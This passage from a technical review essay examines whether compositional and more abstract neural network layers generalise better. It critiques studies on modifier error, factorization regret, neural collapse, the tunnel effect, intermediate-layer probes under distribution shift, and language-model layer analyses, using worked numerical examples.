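This fit explains 73 per cent of the variation in a range of only about five percentage points. The curve has at most 16 points, one for each noise level, and the noise could have changed the error and the accuracy separately. An and Du report that average accuracy fell steadily as they added noise words, so the number of noise words alone would rank the conditions correctly. Their other experiments add little. Making the network deeper changed neither the error nor the accuracy much. Networks trained only on commands with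 a single action had a higher error and lower accuracy, but they had no examples of two actions joined together to learn from.

The target is a more serious problem. If h_e is the vector for "jump" and h_m the vector for "twice", An and Du define the vector for the whole phrase as

h_m(e) = ½(h_e + h_m).

The operator has to predict the average of h_e and h_m, given both vectors. A linear rule that adds them and halves the result does this exactly for any network, trained or untrained. The same rule works for phrases joined by "then", whose target is the average of the two parts. The errors that An and Du report must therefore come from operators that did not learn this rule or, like a purely bilinear one, may be unable to express it. Like TRE, the error also depends on the scale of the activations.

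If the operator received only h_e, as in An and Du's general definition for modifiers, the averaging rule would no longer work, but half of the target would still be a copy of the input. A better target would be a vector the network computes for the whole phrase, such as the one at its last token, with the parts' vectors taken from separate inputs.

The test also mixes generalisation to new combinations with generalisation to longer commands. In the noise experiment, the training commands contained at most two actions, whereas the test commands contained 5 to 12. A network that could combine every action with every modifier might still fail because it had never processed such long commands. Separating the two kinds of generalisation would require testing new combinations of the same length as the training commands.

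In the intervention, An and Du added the modifier error to the training loss and compared networks with the same seed and noise level. The penalty lowered the error (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴) and raised accuracy on the test commands (p = 0.023). Both tests compare averages across only five seeds. The result is evidence that the penalty helped, but the averaging rule can satisfy the penalty, so it does little to make the network more compositional. It might have helped by shrinking the activations or by providing extra training on phrases without noise words. Applying the same penalty to randomly paired words would help rule out these explanations.

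### When concepts interact

An additive representation may also be the wrong goal when the task depends on how concepts interact. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites a later study by Montero and colleagues in which highly disentangled models failed on new combinations when the factors interacted.

*Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) measures how much such interactions matter by comparing two observers who infer one of several hidden variables from a series of clues. The joint observer knows how the hidden variables interact, while the naive observer treats each variable separately and averages over the others. Factorization regret is how far apart their beliefs about the inferred variable are, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

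For example, suppose the task is to infer an object's shape, and all four combinations of shape and colour are equally likely. One clue gives the colour, and the other gives the product sc, which is +1 for red squares and blue circles. Each clue is correct 90 per cent of the time. If the clues are "red" and "+1", the joint observer believes with a probability of 0.82 that the object is a square. Neither clue reveals anything about shape by itself, so the naive observer stays at 0.5. The regret is

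0.82 log₂(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 log₂(0.18/0.5) ≈ 0.32 bits.

Factorization regret describes the task, not a network's layers, so it can't show which layer is more compositional. But it can show when a network needs more than separate information about each variable. In Schwarcz's simulations, fully trained recurrent networks matched the joint observer. Echo state networks, which have fixed random recurrent weights and trained output weights, did no better than the naive observer.

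Schwarcz also trained networks that had to learn the interactions themselves. Each variable had its own set of learned vectors, and products of two variables' vectors gave the strength of their interactions. A tenth of the variables never appeared together in training, and the test used only combinations of these. The networks generalised to these combinations if there were enough variables overall. This representation is compositional, but it combines variables by multiplication, so additive R² could miss it. However, Schwarcz tested it only with two interacting variables at a time.

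### Necessary, sufficient, correlated or causal

Linear readouts transfer with perfect stability only when representations are exact sums with directions at right angles. Correct answers in general do not require this structure, as the layer (2s, 2c, sc) and the successful entangled languages show. The structure is sufficient for linear readouts trained as the theorem assumes, but not for a decoder with several non-linear layers. A high additive R² is therefore more informative about a layer just before the output than about one in the middle of a network.

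The correlations come from comparing networks that also differ in other ways, such as architecture and training data. Layers also often score well on the measures simply because the concepts are easy to read from them. Only An and Du changed a compositionality measure to see whether generalisation improved, and their measure has a trivial solution.

In a stronger causal test, researchers would train networks from scratch without some combinations, estimate the interaction component in one layer from the familiar combinations only, and then shrink that component while leaving the concept directions unchanged. If the interaction causes failures, accuracy on the withheld combinations should rise, and by more than it does after removing an equally large component in a random direction. Accuracy on familiar combinations should stay about the same, because otherwise the change may simply have made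 the concepts easier or harder to read.

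## Whether more abstract layers hold up under distribution shift

Other shifts go beyond new combinations of familiar parts. A photograph may contain unfamiliar noise, or the task may involve kinds of object that the network never learned to tell apart. In many image networks, the last hidden layer is not the best one to read from under such shifts, although we would expect it to be if layers became more abstract with depth and abstraction helped.

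### Comparing layers under shift

To compare layers, researchers freeze a trained network, train a readout (usually a linear probe) on each layer and test each readout on the shifted data. They then compare the best layer with the last hidden layer, which feeds the network's own output weights.

What the comparison shows depends on which data the readout was trained on. A readout trained on the original data succeeds under shift only if the features it relies on keep their meaning, as in a test of transfer between contexts. Training on shifted data can change the readout's weights, so its accuracy then shows only that the layer holds the information in a readable form. For classes the network never saw, researchers have to train the readout on the new data, because it needs examples of a class to learn to name it.

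Choosing the layer on the shifted test set would bias the result upwards. Suppose that the last layer and seven earlier layers all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and that the test set has 500 images. Chance gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the layers' errors are independent, the best of the seven earlier layers will score almost 73 per cent on average, and so appear nearly 3 points better than the last layer. With 100 images the false gain is about 6 points. Real layers make many of the same errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Choosing the layer on one set of shifted images and reporting its accuracy on another avoids this bias, but still assumes that the researcher has examples of the shift in advance.

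### How collapse can erase a distinction

One reason the last layer might do badly is neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) lists its four properties. The representations of each class gather around a single point, and these points are equally spaced and as far apart as possible. The output weights for each class line up with its point, and the network in effect chooses the class whose point is nearest to the input's representation.

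The four averages in Layer A already have this arrangement, because each pair has a cosine of −1/3, the lowest value that all pairs of four vectors can share. A network trained to treat the four combinations of shape and colour as unrelated classes would therefore approach a noise-free version of Layer A, in which the abstraction scores for shape and colour would both be 0.

Collapse has a different effect if the network learns to classify only shape. The following three imaginary layers come from such a network. As before, s is the shape, c is the colour, and the noise is the standard deviation in each direction.

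| Layer | Average representation | Noise | Probe error for shape | Probe error for colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (s, c) | 0.25 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| Partly collapsed | (5s, 0.1c) | 0.1 | below 0.01% | 16% |
| Fully collapsed | (5s, 0) | 0 | below 0.01% | 50% |

The abstraction score for shape is 1 in all three layers, and all three work equally well for the trained task. But a new task that depends on colour becomes harder with each layer, and after full collapse no readout can recover the colour.

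Harun, Gallardo and Kanan measured collapse in the layers of VGG17, a convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse gave less accurate readouts for new classes (correlation −0.60), but were better at detecting that an image belonged to none of the training classes (correlation 0.77). Since these layers come from one network, anything else that changes with depth could produce the same correlations. The researchers therefore also changed the amount of collapse, by adding a penalty in the main part of the network that pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour, and a fixed stage near the output that encourages collapse. They report good results on both tasks across several datasets and architectures, which makes it more likely that collapse itself matters.

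### The tunnel effect

Collapse can begin well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) propose that large image classifiers split into an extractor, the early layers that make the classes linearly separable, and a tunnel, the remaining layers that compress the extractor's output and add little accuracy. They place the start of the tunnel at the layer where a probe for the trained classes reaches 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy.

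On CIFAR-10, the tunnel started at layer 4 of a 13-layer fully connected network, layer 7 of VGG-19 and layer 20 of ResNet-34. Masarczyk and colleagues then trained readouts on ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with different classes. Accuracy on these new classes was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell through it. They had located the tunnel using only the original classes, so they did not choose its start to make this fall look large.

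The fall closely followed the numerical rank of the representations, which dropped to about ten, the number of trained classes. This rank counts the uncorrelated directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest. A low rank shows that the information in other directions has become faint, but a probe may still be able to read it. In the partly collapsed layer above, for example, the variances are about 25 for shape and 0.02 for colour, so the numerical rank is 1, but a probe still reads colour with 84 per cent accuracy.

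Making the fully connected network deeper lengthened the tunnel and left the extractor unchanged. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels. Masarczyk and colleagues also trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch, and these did about as well on the original task if they had at least as many layers as the extractor. In these networks, then, the last layers do not represent ever more abstract concepts. The trained network still depended on them, because resetting their weights to the starting values damaged it.

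### When the tunnel appears

These experiments all used images of 32 by 32 pixels and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested a wider range of conditions with 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. Most of the networks learned 100 ImageNet classes, at resolutions of up to 224 by 224 pixels. For each network, the researchers trained new readouts on eight other image collections, including flowers, birds and aircraft, and calculated the share of accuracy retained:

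100 × (accuracy at the last hidden layer) / (accuracy at the best layer).

A network whose best layer reaches 80 per cent and whose last layer reaches 60 retains 75 per cent. Averaged over the eight collections, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80 per cent, 13 retained 80 to 90, eight retained 90 to 95 and only four retained more. In paired comparisons, three changes had clear effects:

| Change to the network or its training | Share retained before | Share retained after |
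|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips of the training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Removing the first two pooling steps | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Increasing the depth from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |

The number of training classes mattered most. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, using 100 classes instead of 10 greatly reduced the tunnel, whereas adding more images per class did little. Higher resolution moved the start of the tunnel from layer 9 to layer 13 in one 17-layer network, but on average it had little effect on the share retained.

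This share has two weaknesses. Harun and colleagues chose the best layer by the same accuracy they reported, so the share can't exceed 100 per cent and noise can only lower it. Noise could explain some of the weak tunnels, but probably not losses of more than 20 per cent. The share also doesn't show how accurate the best layer is. Another of their measures multiplies the accuracies on the original and new classes, after subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. It fell only from 0.28 to 0.25 when depth increased from 11 to 17 layers. The deeper networks may therefore have had better middle layers or higher accuracy on their original classes, as well as worse last layers.

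Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Six had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had weak ones. The researchers revised the hypothesis to propose that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training images and can take up the whole network. Overlap between the tasks may also help explain why the tunnels were weak or absent. The 1,000 classes include many birds and breeds of dog, and two of the new collections consist of birds and pets, so the original task already rewarded the network for preserving distinctions between similar animals.

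The two studies differ on whether the tunnel depends on the task. Both trained a network on half of a dataset's classes and then on the other half, saved it after each stage, and combined the early layers from one stage with the tunnel from the other. In Masarczyk and colleagues' VGG-19, replacing the first tunnel with the second barely changed accuracy on the first five CIFAR-10 classes, which went from 92.0 to 92.5 per cent. In Harun and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on small images from 50 ImageNet classes at a time, the same swap lowered accuracy from 64.0 to 37.6 per cent. With more classes, the later layers had learned something specific to the first task.

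### The same classes under changed conditions

All these tests used new classes. A consistent encoding should be more useful when the classes stay the same and only the conditions change. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) studied such shifts with frozen, publicly available networks. In the training set of one dataset, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network can learn to rely on the background. The test measures accuracy on the group that the network handles worst, such as waterbirds on land.

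The following results are accuracies on the worst group. Both the network and the readouts were trained only on the original training data.

| Dataset | Last hidden layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (faces, several misleading cues) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The gains were much smaller for other kinds of shift. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise and other corruptions, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 2 to 5 points. On ImageNet objects shown as silhouettes, or with the texture of a different object, the gain was about 2 points, and on two other altered versions of ImageNet it was less than 1.

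Uselis and Oh chose the layer using separate validation images, or half of the test set when a dataset had none. This avoids the bias described above but still requires labelled images from the shifted data. The results favour layers slightly before the end, so they aren't evidence that edge detectors generalise better than object features. In ResNets with eight layers, layer 7 did better than layer 8 on all three datasets in the table. On CelebA, layer 5 reached 80.6 per cent.

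When Uselis and Oh trained the readouts on plenty of shifted data instead, earlier layers of ResNets still did better, by 16.8 points on digits with misleading colours, 6.3 on MultiCelebA, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100. In vision transformers, the differences on the digits and the two corrupted sets ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points. Training these readouts took the whole validation set, so the researchers had to pick the best layer using the test results, which probably makes the gains slightly too high.

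Comparing the two kinds of readout helps to explain the failures. On Waterbirds, readouts trained on shifted data scored 94.0 per cent at layer 7 and 93.9 at layer 8, the last layer, while readouts trained on the original data scored 86.7 and 79.4. The last layer therefore still contained what a linear readout needed to recognise the birds, but training on the original data gave the readout the wrong weights. For the coloured digits in ResNets, retraining the readout on shifted data did not close the gap between layers, so the last layer had made the digit harder to read.

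Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer is more sensitive to the shift. For each group, such as blond men in CelebA, they compare the average squared distance between training images and new images, D_new, with the average squared distance among the training images, D_train:

sensitivity = |1 − D_new / D_train|.

For rare groups, this score was highest in the last hidden layer. But collapse raises it automatically. If D_train is 10 and D_new is 11, the score is 0.1. If a later layer shrinks them to 0.1 and 0.4, the score is 3, although the new images are much closer to the training images. Both sets of images also come from the same group, so the score measures how differently the layer represents training images and new images of the same kind, and does not compare blond men with anyone else.

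That still fits another of their suggestions, that the network memorises training images from rare groups. A memorised image of a blond man would lie close to the rest of its class in the last layer, so a readout trained there would not learn to correct for the misleading cue, even though new images of blond men might lie elsewhere. A readout trained on an earlier layer, where memorisation has had less effect, would learn from more representative examples of the group.

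### The last layers of language models

In *The Generalization Ridge* (2025), Chang, Deng and Chen looked for a similar pattern in language models. They cite *Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues, 2025) among studies that find richer or more robust features in middle layers than in final ones. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and estimated how much information each layer holds about the next token. The estimate peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell.

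Their clearest test used sequences of numbers that rise by a fixed step and wrap round to 0 at 13. After 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 0, 2 and 4, for example, the answer is 6. In the shifted data the numbers wrapped round at a different value, from 5 to 25. For the last five layers of GPT-2 Small, which has 12, the results were:

| Layer | Information estimate | Accuracy when wrapping at 13 | Accuracy when wrapping elsewhere |
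|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 9 | 0.230 | 1.5% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers generalise and the final layers memorise, but the information estimate is poor evidence for this. A model needs about 3 bits of information about the answer to choose correctly among 13 equally likely answers 93 per cent of the time, yet the estimate for layer 12 is almost zero. The method compares how similar the layer's vectors are to each other with how similar the vectors for the answers are, so the sudden drop in the estimate probably reflects a change in the format of the layer's vectors.

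The accuracies are also hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues took the model's answer directly after each layer. This is normally done with the logit lens, which uses output weights that suit the last layer. That may be why layer 8 does far worse than guessing on the familiar sequences but gets a third of the unfamiliar ones right. If the layer already encoded a general rule, it should handle both. From layer 10 to layer 12, accuracy falls by only 7 points on the unfamiliar sequences, while it rises by 40 points on the familiar ones.

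A further experiment by Chang and colleagues provides better evidence. They multiplied the update that each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers makes to the residual stream by an adjustable number, and froze every other weight. Fitting these 12 numbers to shifted sequences raised the model's accuracy on them from 39 to 65 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on familiar sequences from 100 to 72 per cent. The fitted numbers gave less weight to the final layers and more to the middle layers. The model could therefore handle the shift better with the features it already had, and its last layers were tuned to the familiar sequences.

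In another case, this tuning may concern only the form of the answer. After fine-tuning on questions with answers A to E, Llama had an accuracy of 0 per cent on a test that required it to name a family relation from a story. Its accuracy was 21 per cent after its layers were adjusted. Layers that have learned to produce a letter would fail this test even if the model had correctly worked out the relation.

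### New clusters and shuffled labels

The best layer also varies between architectures. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, fine-tuned six pretrained image networks on 15 classes and then showed them images from five new classes. They used two datasets, one of photographs, with five flower species as the new classes, and one of Chinese calligraphy, classified by artist. At each layer, they grouped the new images into five clusters by distance, without using labels, and scored how well the clusters matched the true classes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match).

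In one example, a vision transformer scored 0.24 at layer 1, 0.69 at layer 7 and 0.53 at layer 12. Across the study, this type of network peaked well before the final layer, but Swin, a different image transformer, was always best at its final stage. Each architecture's best layer was usually the same in both datasets. Clustering depends on the scale of each direction, so in the partly collapsed layer above it would separate shapes but miss colour. However, the best layers were mostly the same when measured with linear probes, which can rescale directions. Dyballa and colleagues also found that accuracy on the trained classes could rise during fine-tuning while the separation of the new classes stalled or fell.

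A network that memorises shuffled training labels also does worse on correctly labelled new images. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether this happens because the hidden layers lose information about the true classes or because the output doesn't use it. They report that readouts from the hidden layers predict the true labels of new images substantially better than the networks' own outputs do.

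This is less surprising when the labels are only partly wrong. Randomly reassigning 40 per cent of the labels among ten classes leaves about 64 per cent of the images with the right label, so training still rewards features of the true class. Only a random-network baseline can show how much of the readable information comes from training. Still, the result agrees with the one for Waterbirds, in that a wrong output doesn't mean the last layers have erased the right answer.

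### A bottleneck that seems to help

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, report that forcing a network to compress helped, whereas it should hurt if compression explains why the last layers transfer badly. Their network predicts the next step of a series in which each step is ten numbers. A hidden system with only three changing quantities generates each series, and a random rotation spreads these quantities over the ten numbers. The network has 500 recurrent units with fixed random weights, followed by a narrow trained layer (the bottleneck) and a linear output.

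After training on three systems, the network with a bottleneck could predict new rotations of those systems and three new systems with about the same error. Without the bottleneck, the network fitted the training series but failed on both kinds of new series. The main directions of activity in the bottleneck also matched the three hidden quantities, even for the new systems.

Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for this generalisation. But performance improved as the bottleneck widened, up to ten units, which is the number of outputs. A linear bottleneck of that width doesn't restrict what the network can compute, because any linear map from 500 units to ten outputs can pass through ten units on the way. Its advantage over having no bottleneck must therefore come from how training found the weights. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network could generalise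 in this way without a compressed representation. They also compared different networks, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding that the last layers of a single classifier can be too specialised.

### Whether abstraction or specialisation is to blame

In image classifiers trained on few classes, the layers that discard the most detail transfer worst to new classes, because telling those classes apart depends on details that were irrelevant to the original task. If abstraction means discarding detail, these results count against the claim that more abstract layers generalise better.

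If abstraction means encoding a concept in the same way in every context, the failures on new classes are not evidence against abstraction. The fully collapsed layer for shape has a perfect abstraction score, but it fails on colour because it is specialised and no longer encodes it. Yang and colleagues' theory predicts this, because each layer moves closer to the structure of the training targets, weakening any concept the targets leave out. The theory also fits the absence of tunnels in most networks trained on 1,000 varied classes, where the targets require many more distinctions.

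The results for Waterbirds and CelebA are more relevant to this second meaning, because the classes stayed the same and the readouts had to carry over to unusual groups. In both datasets, the last layer was probably less abstract than the layer before it. It may have encoded the class consistently for the images it had memorised, but it did not do so consistently enough for new images from rare groups. This is an inference, because Uselis and Oh measured accuracy and distances but not whether the direction for "waterbird" was the same on land as on water.
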